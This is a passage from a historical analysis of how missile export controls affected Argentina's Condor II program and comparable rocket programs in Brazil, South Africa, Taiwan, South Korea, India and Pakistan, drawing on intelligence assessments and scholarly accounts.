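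The Falklands War of 1982 made the air force more ambitious. France cut off arms sales early in the fighting and left Argentina with five Exocet anti-ship missiles for the whole war. Argentine pilots had to fly long distances over water to reach the British fleet, and 55 combat pilots died. According to Busso's *La relación Argentina-Estados Unidos en la post-guerra fría*, which draws on interviews with air force officers and diplomats, commanders confined about fifty discontented officers to the air force's staff college for two months after the war. The officers used the time to draw up a plan for the "Air Force of 2000". They believed their service had not been beaten in combat, and they never again wanted to depend on foreign arms sellers. The plan included a radar aircraft, a jet called the Pampa and a bigger Condor.

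The Condor I could not reach the Falklands from the mainland, so the air force set it aside for the Condor II, a planned two-stage missile that would carry about 500 kg. Estimates of its planned range run from 750 to 1,000 km, and Bowen gives 800 to 1,000 km. The officers had wanted independence from foreign suppliers, but the Condor II needed them at almost every step.

After civilian rule returned in 1983, the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, cut the military budget and put former junta leaders on trial, but he kept the missile project. His officials told Busso and others that Argentina had already spent $300 million on it, that it would bring the country closer to space technology, and that it might deter Britain while Argentina could not easily buy arms. The political scientist Scott Tollefson, whose account the Nuclear Threat Initiative summarises, says civilian leaders also saw the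 project as a way to attract European technology. On 9 April 1985 Alfonsín signed secret decree 604, which approved both Condor projects and four contracts that the air force had agreed the previous December. The contracts covered technology, raw materials, exports and relations between the partners.

Consen brought Egypt into the project in 1983 and 1984, and Iraq joined through Egypt. Argentina was to lead the development and flight testing, and Egypt was to build a twin of the Argentine factory. Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, or more than $3 billion, which puts the total budget at about $4 billion. Egypt called the missile the Vector, and the joint project with Iraq was called Badr-2000. According to Bowen, American intelligence concluded in July 1988 that the ultimate aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

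Alfonsín's officials always denied that Iraq had taken part, but CIA analysts thought otherwise in *Egypt* (1988), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2021. They thought that Iraq was probably providing most of the money for Egypt's share of the work, and that Egypt was passing Condor technology to Baghdad. In 1993 UN inspectors in Iraq found two rocket motors with serial numbers from the Argentine factory.

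### Foreign parts and unfinished work

More than 150 West European engineers and 20 companies worked on the Condor II. Bowas, an Austrian-German firm, built the solid-fuel factory at Falda del Carmen, near Córdoba. SNIA-BPD, a subsidiary of the Italian carmaker Fiat, provided propellant and mixing technology and supervised production. It also provided the flexible nozzle for steering, which OTA thought developing countries would find hard to master. Another Italian firm, Rata, made steering equipment. France's Sagem supplied guidance technology, West Germany's MAN supplied mobile launchers, and MBB contributed simulation and systems integration.

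So European contractors were responsible for most of the hard problems in building a missile. Foreigners also ran much of the project from day to day. An Argentine commodore formally commanded Falda del Carmen, but Busso's sources in the foreign ministry said a German named Gutkendorf directed it in practice until 1990.

Argentina made motors and airframes for the Condor II. It had reportedly built five prototypes by April 1990, and 14 first-stage motors were in storage at Falda del Carmen in August 1992. The program was less advanced than it looks from these numbers. In September 1989 the air force chief, José Juliá, told American officials that Argentina had developed only a solid-fuel motor and an airframe, and had no guidance system. His account was incomplete, because four years later the air force handed over two electronic guidance systems and three computers. But having this equipment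 does not mean that Argentina had a guidance system that could steer the missile.

The second stage was one of two engineering problems that remained unsolved. Hardin said the designers had first based it on a liquid-fuel engine from an upper stage of Europe's Ariane space launcher. They later designed a solid-fuel version, which raised the cost and required new ways to separate the stages and to cut off a solid motor at the right speed. The CIA had also noticed in April 1988 that Argentina and Egypt were still unsure about the second stage.

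The other problem was guidance. According to the journalists Eduardo Barcelona and Julio Villalonga, work stopped in the last three months of 1988 because engineers could not program the link between the guidance system and the controls that moved the missile. OTA found the same weakness in other countries' programs.

The air force flew a smaller missile, the Alacrán, at least three times, but reports conflict on whether the Condor II ever flew. A Brazilian newspaper reported a successful Condor II test in April 1989, and the chronology lists another in July 1990, in which one stage travelled more than 160 km. But its source for the second test is a news report from April 1990, so the date at least must be wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also mentions a "dummy flight test" in 1988 that revealed serious faults. Most of the people Busso consulted agreed that engineers had fired the motors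 on test stands but had never flown the missile. They also described a proposal to launch one in southern Argentina, which the foreign minister, Dante Caputo, opposed because it would further damage relations with Britain. To show how much work remained, Busso notes that the United States tested its fairly simple Lance missile 150 times before it proved reliable.

### Why the first controls leaked

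In its first year, the regime did little to slow the Condor II. In April 1988 the CIA judged that Western technology, including the steering system, had helped Argentina and Egypt make progress over the previous 18 months, and the regime had existed for the last 12 of them. In August 1987 Egypt was still expecting a West German company to deliver a 300-gallon propellant mixer, a controlled item large enough to fill a two-tonne motor in one batch.

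Bowen blames lax enforcement by several West European members, whose trade policies put promoting exports ahead of controlling them. Italy had also agreed to the regime's rules before it had a law to punish people for breaking them. Italian prosecutors charged nine former SNIA employees in 1989 with illegally supplying missile technology, but all nine were cleared in 1992 because their work predated the Italian law on such exports.

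Washington also sometimes put other interests ahead of stopping the missile. The Los Angeles Times' *3rd World Missiles Linked to German, Italian Firms*, published in February 1989, reported that it had quietly imposed a six-month suspension on SNIA to dissuade the company from helping the project. American officials admitted that this seemed to have failed. They lifted the suspension in April 1988, apparently because they considered SNIA a promising partner for President Reagan's space-based missile defence program.

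Some suppliers were also based in countries outside the regime. Consen had its headquarters in Switzerland and affiliates in Austria, and the Swedish firm Saab-Scania had supplied launch technology for the Condor I. In November 1989 Swedish officials were investigating another company, Bofors, over its alleged role. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden did not join the regime until the early 1990s, so a contractor under pressure in Munich or Rome could route business through a neighbouring country that had not agreed to the controls.

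Pressure on companies in the regime's member countries at first mostly changed where they worked. Busso reports that some suppliers could no longer carry out certain tasks at home and moved them to Argentina. Alfonsín made this possible on 13 August 1987 by signing another secret decree, number 1315, which revised the contracts and approved a new company, Intesa, owned jointly by the air force and two firms from the Consen group. Under this arrangement, Argentina kept importing important parts, including computers, an inertial guidance system and control cabins. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) likewise wrote in April 1990 that the regime had made covert cooperation more important.

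### Tighter enforcement from 1988

The Condor II's first serious setback was an American criminal case. In June 1988 US authorities exposed a network that was smuggling missile materials to Egypt, and charged the Egyptian-born Abdelkader Helmy with conspiracy. In 1991 Helmy pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds (198 kg) of MX-4926, a carbon composite fabric used to protect rocket nozzles from hot exhaust. The conspirators broke the law to get the fabric, so they probably had no good substitute.

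The DIA told the federal prosecutor in September 1989 that without the network's purchases, "completion of the Cóndor missile program is doubtful." That is unusually direct evidence that one group of controlled materials mattered. But the agency was writing for a prosecutor who needed to show that the crime was serious, and it did not estimate how long finding another source would take. Federal investigators also started work in 1986, before the regime existed, so the case shows the value of enforcing national export law more than that of the international agreement.

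The indictments seem to have broken up the Condor II network slowly. American officials still saw German and Italian help reaching the project eight months after the charges, though Owen Sirrs, a historian of Egypt's missile programs quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, concludes that the indictments "broke up the Condor II network." The case probably did more damage in Cairo, where President Hosni Mubarak dismissed his defence minister, Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, over the smuggling, in 1988 according to the overview or April 1989 according to the chronology. Egypt had left the project by September 1989.

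At their first policy meeting, in Rome in September 1988, the regime's members stressed the need to restrain the Condor II, even though Argentina said it was a satellite launcher. The next month, American officials stopped the US subsidiary of a British company from selling solid-propellant mixers to Iraq. After President Bush took office in January 1989, his administration pressed West Germany and Italy to improve their export controls, and in some cases helped them do so.

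European governments then began to act against the suppliers. West German customs officers raided MBB's offices in April 1989. MBB has given inconsistent accounts of its role. It told the BBC it had withdrawn in 1985, but admitted to carrying out a feasibility study for the Condor II as late as 1987. In 1991 it said it had left in 1986. In July 1989 Italian police detained the nine former SNIA employees, searched company offices and seized missile parts and nozzle components. Consen had filed for bankruptcy in Switzerland a month earlier, and by November 1990 its main companies were being wound up.

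The Condor II project at Falda del Carmen was supposed to get the missile's fins from an Italian manufacturer, but production was stuck at the end of 1988. The manager in charge, Albino Bertolina, decided to make both the fins and the airframes in Argentina. Losing a supplier of fairly simple metal parts caused delays and added expense but did not stop the work. The project had no similar local replacement for the engineers who knew how to connect the guidance and control systems.

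Export controls were one of several pressures driving those engineers away. In late 1988 a bomb exploded in front of a truck that was due to take German and Italian technicians to Egypt's missile factory. By late 1990 MBB's former missile specialists had retired, and The Independent cited threats to their safety, bad publicity and government pressure as reasons.

### When the program ended

Sources disagree about when the Condor II ended, though each date marks a real event. Bowen gives 1990, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview gives 1993, and the CIA described the work as virtually halted by July 1989.

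| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | Work has almost stopped in Argentina and Egypt. Carlos Menem succeeds Alfonsín as president. |
| September 1989 | The US State Department says Egypt has withdrawn. Menem says Argentina will continue. |
| 21 April 1990 | Argentina's defence minister announces that the project is frozen. |
| 20 July 1990 | Menem secretly dissolves Intesa and cancels its contracts. |
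| 28 May 1991 | The government publicly cancels the missile and orders the air force to give up its parts. |
| January 1993 | A first shipment of parts leaves for Spain, on the way to destruction in the United States. |
| September 1993 | A second shipment includes guidance parts that air force officers had hidden. |
| November 1993 | Argentina joins the MTCR. |

American officials had trouble telling whether the program had ended. A US military report of December 1989 noted that Menem had supposedly ordered an end to it in October, but that there were many signs to the contrary in November and December. When Juliá assured Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department in May 1990 that the project had died, Bartholomew replied that it had "died many times, but still it continues dying."

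July 1989 is the most important date for judging the controls, because whatever stopped work on the Condor II must have happened by then. Later events can explain only why Argentina never resumed the work, and why it gave up the motors, guidance sets and computers that would have let it do so.

### Testing the explanations

As an explanation, the technology embargo fits the events of 1988 and 1989 reasonably well. American and European authorities cut off materials, raided suppliers and made the work risky for engineers, and the project came to a halt. *Iraqi Ballistic Missile Developments*, a top-secret CIA assessment of June 1990 excerpted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, attributed the standstill to international pressure, the Missile Technology Control Regime and technical difficulties. It singled out setbacks in guidance and control as the reason Argentina had not managed a first flight.

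But the guidance trouble began in late 1988, before the German raid, the Italian arrests and Consen's bankruptcy. Argentina had imported an inertial system and computers by then or soon afterwards. The embargo therefore probably didn't cause the trouble, although it made it much harder to hire people who could fix it. This fits the earlier evidence on tacit knowledge, since the project lacked experienced people at least as much as equipment.

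Lack of money explains the standstill at least as well. Iraq withdrew its funding in 1989, after the war with Iran had drained its finances and oil prices had fallen. Argentina could not replace the money. By July 1989 its prices were rising by 150 percent a month and its government was $4 billion behind on foreign debt payments. Juliá said that guidance work had been idle for several months for lack of funds. Busso writes that when he took command in July, the project was already suspended because it lacked money and foreign support.

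The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that continuing alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion. That seems high, since it would pay for 16 years of a domestic missile program at Hayes's yearly cost. But the government could not pay its creditors, and it could not have afforded even a quarter of that sum.

The project's loss of money was connected to its loss of technology. Egypt left after the Helmy case embarrassed its government, and Iraq had relied on Egypt for access to the project. A partner paying for 200 missiles also has less reason to continue when the suppliers are under investigation and the missile can't fly. But Iraq was still interested in the Condor II. In June 1990 the CIA believed that Iraq was still trying to make its own version and would be the first of the three countries to produce it. There is no record of why Iraq stopped paying Argentina, so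 nobody can say how much of the funding would have continued without the controls.

Direct American pressure on Argentina came too late to explain the standstill. Busso finds that before 1988 the United States had no policy aimed specifically at ending the missile, and that it expressed concern to Alfonsín's government only three times, once in a newspaper column by the ambassador. The last time was in November 1988, when Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told Argentina's defence secretary that the missile was upsetting the military balance in the Middle East. The Argentine official replied that his government would promise not to export such technology if others did the same, but would not give it up on its own.

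The pressure grew much stronger after Menem became president. From September 1989, American officials raised the Condor with him, his ministers and the air force, and linked the issue to whatever each of them wanted. A Pentagon official told Juliá that Argentina would receive no credits or help while the program continued. In September 1990 the US embassy's science counsellor said that a joint satellite would not be launched until Argentina explained the Condor. According to Bowen, Washington also tried to persuade Argentina that a newcomer could not recover the cost of developing space launchers in a market with established competitors.

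Argentina was rewarded for its cooperation. It signed an agreement with NASA in August 1991 to develop its first satellite, and in May 1992 Juliá announced the purchase of 40 American Skyhawk aircraft. A memorandum of February 1993 opened the way for Argentina to buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems. When the last missile parts left Argentina that September, the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reported that Argentina wanted the right to buy sensitive American technology in return.

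Menem did not oppose the missile when he took office, so his wish to move closer to Washington is hard to separate from these offers. He had defended the missile during the election campaign as a peaceful project, and in September 1989, just after meeting Bush, he told reporters that Argentina would continue with it. Domingo Cavallo, who was foreign minister and later economy minister, gave another reason for the change in his 1997 memoir. He wrote that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, told Menem that September that he expected access to the missile in return for helping to fund Menem's campaign, and that the conversation made Menem more determined to stop the program. But Cavallo's book was an exposé of corruption in Menem's government, and his story is hard to reconcile with Menem's public defence of the missile that month.

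Menem clearly wanted American support for his economic reforms. Cavallo moved to the economy ministry in early 1991, in the middle of a debt crisis. He concluded that Argentina could not have good relations with the United States or get World Bank help with its debt while it kept the Condor. He and the new foreign minister, Guido Di Tella, wanted the missile destroyed in a way that foreigners could verify. The defence minister, Antonio Erman González, sided with the air force and wanted to recycle the equipment for civilian use. The ministers argued for 43 days before the government announced its decision on 28 May 1991.

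The air force kept resisting. Its leaders called the equipment national property and demanded written orders before they would destroy it. Officers hid nozzles and guidance parts on a ranch near Falda del Carmen, so the first shipment in January 1993 contained only the less important items. Washington sent back a detailed list of what was missing, and the rest left on 27 September. That second shipment required an elected government willing to overrule its officers and an American embassy that kept checking, because an embargo could not remove parts the air force already had.

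Bowen concludes that the project ended largely because of the embargo and American diplomatic pressure. That is a fair account of the whole period from 1988 to 1993, but it leaves out the shortage of money, which probably did as much as the embargo to stop the work. Busso ranks outside forces, above all American pressure, ahead of Argentine domestic politics. The timing supports her ranking for the decision to dismantle the missile, but the ranking explains much less about the standstill that Menem inherited.

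Tollefson puts more weight on the end of the Cold War. He argues that the Soviet collapse of 1991 took away one of Argentina's most important trading partners and helped push Menem towards the West. That may explain why Menem persisted despite air force resistance in 1992 and 1993, but not the freeze of April 1990 or the cancellation of May 1991, which both came before the Soviet Union broke up.

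Argentine officials gave mixed reasons. The defence minister who announced the freeze in April 1990 attributed it to a political decision and a lack of funds. Four days later Menem said that work had stopped "some time ago" because there was no money, and that he also wanted to avoid a confrontation with the United States. Both men had reason to play down foreign pressure. Alfonsín, who had reason to emphasize it, in 1997 called the cancellation a useless gesture to satisfy American demands.

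The sequence of events suggests that tighter controls, unsolved engineering problems and the loss of Iraqi money stopped the work by mid-1989, and that American pressure and Menem's economic priorities then led to the program's cancellation. The controls helped the diplomats, because it is much easier to persuade a president to give up a missile that doesn't fly and has no paying customers than one ready for production.

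### What Argentina would have built without the controls

In April 1988 the CIA forecast that full-scale production in Argentina might begin by 1990. European suppliers were still working almost freely at the time, so this comes close to a forecast of what would have happened without effective controls. It was probably too optimistic about the schedule, because the second stage was unsettled, the missile had not flown, and the guidance problems appeared only a few months later. China had needed two years to recover from the failure of its first medium-range missile, and it did not depend on contractors from half a dozen countries, as Argentina did.

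With willing suppliers and Iraqi money, Argentina might have begun flight tests in about 1990 and had a usable missile a few years later. But the money would probably not have lasted that long. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and immediately came under UN sanctions, which would have ended legal payments to a joint missile project whatever the MTCR's members had done. Argentina would then have faced its debt crisis with an expensive missile and no foreign partner. The most likely result is a small number of flight-tested missiles with poor accuracy by the early or mid-1990s, far fewer than the 400 the partners had planned to deliver. Menem might still have traded them away, but he would have had more to give up and could have asked for more in return.

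The CIA's 1990 assessment of Iraq, a determined and better-funded partner in the Condor II, gives a rough idea of what the embargo could do without the diplomacy. Analysts expected Iraq to begin producing its version of the missile in the early 1990s if foreign help continued, and in the middle or late 1990s if it stopped, a delay of several years. They also thought Iraq's missile projects would be "difficult, if not impossible, to stop". Argentina had less money and might have been delayed longer, but nothing in its engineering record suggests that the embargo alone would have stopped it permanently.

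A single case can show how this kind of delay happens, but not how often controls succeed. The Condor II was an unusually easy target because most of its suppliers were in countries allied with the United States, most of its money came from abroad, and Argentina badly needed American help with its debts. It is also famous because it ended, and a history based only on cancelled programs would make the controls look more effective than they are.

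Argentine engineers kept what they had learned after the missile was dismantled. Twenty of them, most of whom had worked on the Condor, built a small photographic satellite that a Russian rocket put into orbit in August 1996. In 2007 and 2008 Argentina's civilian space agency launched a new liquid-fuelled rocket, the Tronador I, in a project that again employed engineers from the Condor program.

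## Six other programs under the same controls

The Condor II had too many problems at once to show what the controls achieve on their own. Brazil, South Africa, Taiwan, South Korea, India and Pakistan faced the same controls in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan gave up rockets that worried the US government, and South Korea accepted limits on its rockets. India and Pakistan continued their programs. Both now have missiles that can carry a nuclear warhead 1,200 km, according to Spector (2018) in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*.

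### Brazil's satellite launcher

Brazil began building its Sonda research rockets in the 1960s with American help. In 1979 it started a national space program to produce four small satellites, a launch site at Alcântara near the equator, and a launcher called the VLS, based on the Sonda rockets. *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen 1996) describes how two Brazilian companies, Orbita and Avibras, began developing ballistic missiles from the same technology in the mid-1980s. The largest was to carry up to a tonne over 1,000 km. The air force was developing the launcher, Avibras was selling artillery rockets to Iraq, and Brazil had a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials therefore assumed that anything sold for the launcher could end up in a missile.

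The clearest account of the embargo's effects is a confidential cable that the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1990) sent to its embassy in Washington. Brazil's engineers had planned to buy many of the launcher's parts abroad, mainly in France and the United States, because they lacked the money and staff to make everything themselves. From 1987, American officials watched for these purchases and blocked them. The engineers then had to design their own inertial instruments, electronics, engine controls and motor-tube materials. The completion date slipped from 1989 to the end of 1993.

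The ministry had no obvious reason to mislead its own embassy, and it listed repeated budget cuts ahead of the embargo as a cause of delay. The cuts also delayed Brazil's first satellite, but the embargo did not. By August 1990 the satellite was in assembly tests, while the launcher was still more than three years from completion. A satellite weighing less than 115 kg is much easier to build than a launcher, so the embargo explains only part of that gap. In a single letter, the air force invited foreign companies to bid for launching the satellite and to supply inertial guidance systems and navigation computers for the VLS.

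Arianespace, the European launch company, had already offered Brazil its liquid-fuelled Viking engines, and the ability to make them, to help win a contract to launch two Brazilian satellites. The Bush administration persuaded the French government not to approve the transfer.

Washington was more lenient with an American company. Brazil had sent seven VLS motor casings to a firm in Chicago for heat treatment, which strengthens the metal to withstand the stress of launch. The State Department licensed the work, but the government suspended the licence after Pentagon specialists saw the case. State argued that cancelling the licence would damage relations with Brazil and weaken President Fernando Collor, who favoured nonproliferation. It won, and the casings left for Brazil in September 1990.

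Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group that tracked such exports, attacked the decision before a House subcommittee a week later. In his testimony, *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts* (1990), he pointed out that the general most responsible for the VLS was by then leading a Brazilian rocket team in Iraq. He estimated that the VLS, used as a missile, could carry a 500 kg payload more than 2,000 miles (3,200 km). He also asked how Washington could object to French engines for a launcher and then treat the same launcher's casings. The State Department told its partners that American policy had not changed and revoked its remaining agreements for such work.

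The casings hurt American credibility more than they helped the VLS, because Brazil's main obstacle was guidance. In 1992 a Defense Department study found the launcher particularly weak in inertial navigation and control, a problem that Argentina's engineers had also failed to solve. Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, the VLS manager, said that Brazil had wanted to import a complete inertial platform but the United States would not allow it. According to Ribeiro, quoted by Furniss in the magazine Flight International, Brazil instead bought parts and software on the black market from Russia, France, Italy, Germany and even the United States. Ribeiro said that Brazil had now "mastered the guidance technology". Bowen doubted this, because guidance was still one of the main reasons for the launcher's delays in 1996.

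By then Brazil had joined the regime. It put a civilian agency in charge of its space program in February 1994, passed an export control law in October 1995, and became a member a few days later. The members required it to end Avibras's missile projects but let it keep the VLS. This was possible because the Clinton administration had changed American policy in September 1993 so that new members no longer had to give up civilian rockets and could apply to buy controlled space technology. Several members of Congress objected, and some critics said the regime was becoming a "missile supermarket". Washington also waived sanctions over a Russian sale to Brazil. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil Missile Milestones* identifies the goods sold as carbon-fibre technology for motor cases.

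Brazilian officials had seen this as a trade for years. After an American delegation visited in May 1992, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) wrote that the new understanding should produce "specific benefits". In return, Brazil would tighten its export controls and accept nuclear inspections. France's Sagem, which had worked on the Condor II, was one possible guidance supplier after Brazil joined the regime.

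The VLS first flew in November 1997, after Brazil had joined the regime and eight years after the completion date in the original plan. The Los Angeles Times article *Researchers in Brazil Aiming for the Stars* reports that one of its four boosters malfunctioned about a minute into the flight. The rocket veered off course, and controllers blew it up along with its satellite. The embargo had hurt Brazil's work on guidance most, so the booster failure shows that the program had other serious problems. The embargo probably caused several years of the delay, but budget cuts and ordinary engineering trouble also contributed.

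Bowen traces Brazil's change of policy to the return of civilian rule. Bowen adds that relations with Argentina had improved, the embargo had nearly halted work on the VLS launcher, and Brazil hoped for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Brazil's arms industry had also lost most of its export business after the Iran-Iraq war, so there was less money to be made from missiles. Brazil gave up military missiles it no longer had much use for in exchange for help with the launcher, which it still wanted.

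### South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea

South Africa's supplier was Israel. In September 1991, the United States imposed sanctions on the South African state arms company, Armscor, for importing Israeli missile technology. It also threatened Israeli companies with sanctions, which persuaded Israel to follow the regime's guidelines. Henry Sokolski, then a Pentagon official, took part in the talks that followed. He writes in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993) that officials thought the sanctions on South Africa would do no further economic harm, because anti-apartheid laws already blocked American exports. But President F. W. de Klerk telephoned President Bush within 48 hours to object.

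The State Department quickly offered to lift the sanctions if South Africa kept only a peaceful launcher and let inspectors check it. Sokolski opposed this, arguing that engineers could reprogram a launcher to fly as a missile within hours. He was exaggerating, since American analysts later judged such conversions to be difficult. His economic argument was better. A study he had commissioned from the RAND Corporation found that South Africa could not profit from launching satellites because the market was too small.

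At a dinner in Cape Town, the foreign minister, Pik Botha, asked what South Africa would get for giving up the rocket. Sokolski replied that ending the project would free up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 trained engineers for other work. The government stopped subsidising the rocket, and the project's managers spent a year looking for European customers without success. Officials at the International Monetary Fund said they would find it hard to approve new loans while the government funded the rocket. Botha announced the end of the project on 30 June 1993, and South Africa joined the regime in 1995.

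Sokolski credits an American strategy that he helped to design, so his account probably understates other causes. South Africa's white government was preparing to hand over power and needed foreign investment. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, who later advised two UN expert panels on missiles, thinks that in South Africa, Brazil and Argentina, domestic change and a safer region mattered at least as much as the technology embargo. Bowen adds that South Africa expected membership to give it better access to sensitive technology. The loss of Israeli help must have made the rocket harder to finish, but nobody has estimated the delay.

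American officials made the same economic argument to Taiwan and South Korea in 1990 and 1991, and both suspended their space launcher programs. Neither Bowen nor Sokolski names a part whose absence stopped the work. Both governments depended heavily on the United States for their defence, which gave Washington influence it didn't have over Brazil or India.

South Korea had already made such a bargain in 1979, a year after it tested a ballistic missile and eight years before the regime began. It agreed not to develop missiles with a range of more than 180 km and received American components and technology in return. South Korean officials later complained that the agreement was also holding back their civilian rockets, and asked to be released from their 1991 promise not to acquire a space launcher.

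Karp reports that South Korea joined the regime in 2001 only after winning assurances that it could build missiles within the 300/500 threshold and larger space rockets. Later agreements raised the range limit, and by 2018 Spector listed South Korea among the states with missiles above the threshold. American pressure therefore limited the range of its missiles for about two decades but did not end its interest in longer-range ones. Taiwan dropped its launcher in 1990, but Sidhu notes that both Taiwan and South Korea later built advanced cruise missiles.

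### India and the Russian cryogenic engine

India wanted a rocket that could put heavy communications satellites into high orbits, so it needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Liquid hydrogen is hard to handle because it has to be kept at about −253°C, but burning it with oxygen produces a very fast exhaust. By the rocket equation, an upper stage gaining 4 km/s needs a mass ratio of about 2.5 if its exhaust speed is 4.4 km/s. At 3 km/s, typical of propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures, it needs about 3.8. The cryogenic stage can therefore carry a much heavier satellite for the same starting weight.

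The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) tested a small cryogenic engine, with one tonne of thrust, in 1989. It decided to buy a larger one because developing its own would take too long and might fail. Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Rocket Engines from Russia* (1993), a minister's written answer to India's lower house of parliament, gives the terms. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed, for 2.35 billion rupees, to supply two complete stages by 1995 and to transfer the technology for making more in India. India hoped to have its new launcher, the GSLV, within five years.

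Congress had passed its missile sanctions law two months earlier. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) says that the United States changed the law specifically to punish countries like India, but Bowen reports that Congress was particularly concerned about the European companies that had supplied the Condor II. The law still applied to the engine deal, and in May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both agencies. For two years they could not receive licensed American exports, sell to the United States or win American government contracts. The State Department's announcement, *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), offered to consider a waiver if the agencies ended the deal.

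They did not, and the Indian minister told parliament in February 1993 that the sanctions had had only a "minimal impact". The Clinton administration got further by offering Russia entry to the commercial satellite launch market and a part in the planned space station if it cut back the Indian contract. Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, announced in Washington on 20 July 1993 that Russia would sell India finished engines but no more technology. That September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, the United States promised Russia $400 million over four years for space services and let it launch more Western satellites.

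Koptev was open about the motive. He told Russian legislators that American goodwill was worth about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). The $350 million is hard to reconcile with the price given to India's parliament, about $76 million at mid-1990s exchange rates, though Koptev may have been counting later orders. By either figure, the American offer was worth more to a space agency short of cash.

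Critics have always doubted that the engine had much to do with missiles. The Wire, an Indian news site, points out that a cryogenic rocket takes days to prepare, too long for a missile that has to be ready at short notice. The United States based its case partly on India's record of moving technology from its civilian rockets to its military ones, and the regime covers space launchers even when they are not meant for military use.

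The scaled-back deal gave India seven complete stages. India may also have received much of the technology that the deal no longer allowed. Bowen cites reports that Russia kept sending it in 1993 after promising to stop, and that 60 to 80 percent of the transfers went through. In September 1993, Indian space scientists said they already had drawings of the engine, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*.

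India began developing its own engine in 1994. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reports that the government approved 3.35 billion rupees ($108 million) for the project and expected to test the engine by the end of 1998. The engine first flew on 15 April 2010, but the flight failed. It flew successfully on 5 January 2014, about 15 years later than planned and nearly 20 years after the project began.

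If the reports of transfers are right, India spent those years with most of the Russian documents, complete Russian stages to examine, and a small engine of its own that had worked. This supports the argument that drawings do not contain everything a builder needs to know. India lost the engineers who would have taught its factories how to make the engine. But it also had less reason to hurry, because the imported stages let the GSLV fly. India had used five of them by August 2010, according to Lok Sabha's *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010).

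The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) argues that India should have had its own engine two decades earlier, around 1994, but even the first Russian stages weren't due by then. With Russian help, an Indian factory might have produced a working engine in about 2000, so a delay of 10 to 15 years is more realistic. The delay to this satellite-launch engine may be the longest for any single component in the regime's record.

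India's missiles didn't use that engine. India first tested the Agni missile in 1989 and by 2012 was developing a version with a range of about 5,000 km. Bowen thought in 1997 that Indian missiles would have been much further along without the embargo, although he doesn't say which missing parts had delayed them. He explains that India had started early, obtained Western technology before the suppliers cut it off, and then learned to make many of the embargoed items at home. Sidhu says India officially justified its missile program partly as a way to become less vulnerable to embargoes. The controls may therefore have strengthened domestic support for the program while making it harder to carry out.

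India joined the regime on 27 June 2016 without giving up any of its missiles. *India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Chaurasiya and Yadav, 2024) traces its admission to the nuclear cooperation agreement it negotiated with the United States in the 2000s, its growing ability to make missiles and space rockets, and its appeal as a market. India had followed the regime's guidelines voluntarily since 2008 and signed an international code of conduct on ballistic missiles shortly before it joined.

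Membership then directly helped India's weapons program. Russia could not help a non-member build a cruise missile with a range above 300 km, so Russia and India had kept the range of their joint BrahMos missile just below that limit. South Asian Voices reports that the two countries extended it to 450 km after India joined.

### Pakistan and the M-11

Pakistan could get from China what the regime's members would not sell it. China said its M-11 export missile had a range of 280 km, but American officials said it crossed the 300/500 threshold with a lighter warhead.

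The physics supports them. By the flat-Earth formula, increasing the range from 280 to 300 km takes only 3.5 percent more speed at burnout. With an exhaust speed of 2.45 km/s, a builder can gain that speed by cutting the missile's weight at burnout by about 5 percent. If the missile weighs two tonnes at burnout, the cut is less than 100 kg, so a missile with a warhead heavier than about 600 kg could lose that weight and still carry enough payload to cross the threshold. In 1992 China's leaders promised in writing to observe the guidelines, and Washington lifted an earlier set of sanctions over M-11 technology, but China still did not accept that the guidelines covered the M-11.

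China and the United States settled the question in 1994, after further American sanctions over M-11 sales to Pakistan. China accepted that the rules cover any missile with enough energy to carry 500 kg over 300 km, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertised combination of range and payload". It also agreed not to export such missiles, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

Experts disagree about what Pakistan had received by then. Karp and Sidhu say China delivered M-11s in the early 1990s, but Spector counts China's decision not to transfer them in 1992 as one of the regime's successes. The American sanctions make it unlikely that China sent nothing, although the United States could have imposed them over components rather than whole missiles.

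The 1994 agreement covered finished missiles, and China went on helping Pakistan make its own. By August 1996 there were reports that China was supplying blueprints, technology and equipment for an M-11 factory. As a non-member, China was not bound by the regime's ban on exporting missile factories. In July 1997 Pakistan tested the Hatf III, which had an expected range of 600 km. Some observers suspected that it was really a Chinese M-9. Pakistan also obtained the Nodong, a missile with a range of 1,000 km, from North Korea.

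Spector quotes two former American officials who counted four Chinese promises to stop missile exports between 1992 and 2000. Chinese companies kept selling missile-related technology throughout that period. Bowen blames the sales on a fragmented political system in which arms exporters could act largely as they liked, and says that China resented rules that limited missile exports but not America's aircraft exports.

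None of these sources gives evidence that the regime delayed Pakistan by any particular length of time. American pressure on China may have reduced the number of complete missiles that Pakistan received. But if China responded by helping to build a factory, Pakistan may have ended up more self-sufficient than if it had bought the missiles.

### Why some states stopped

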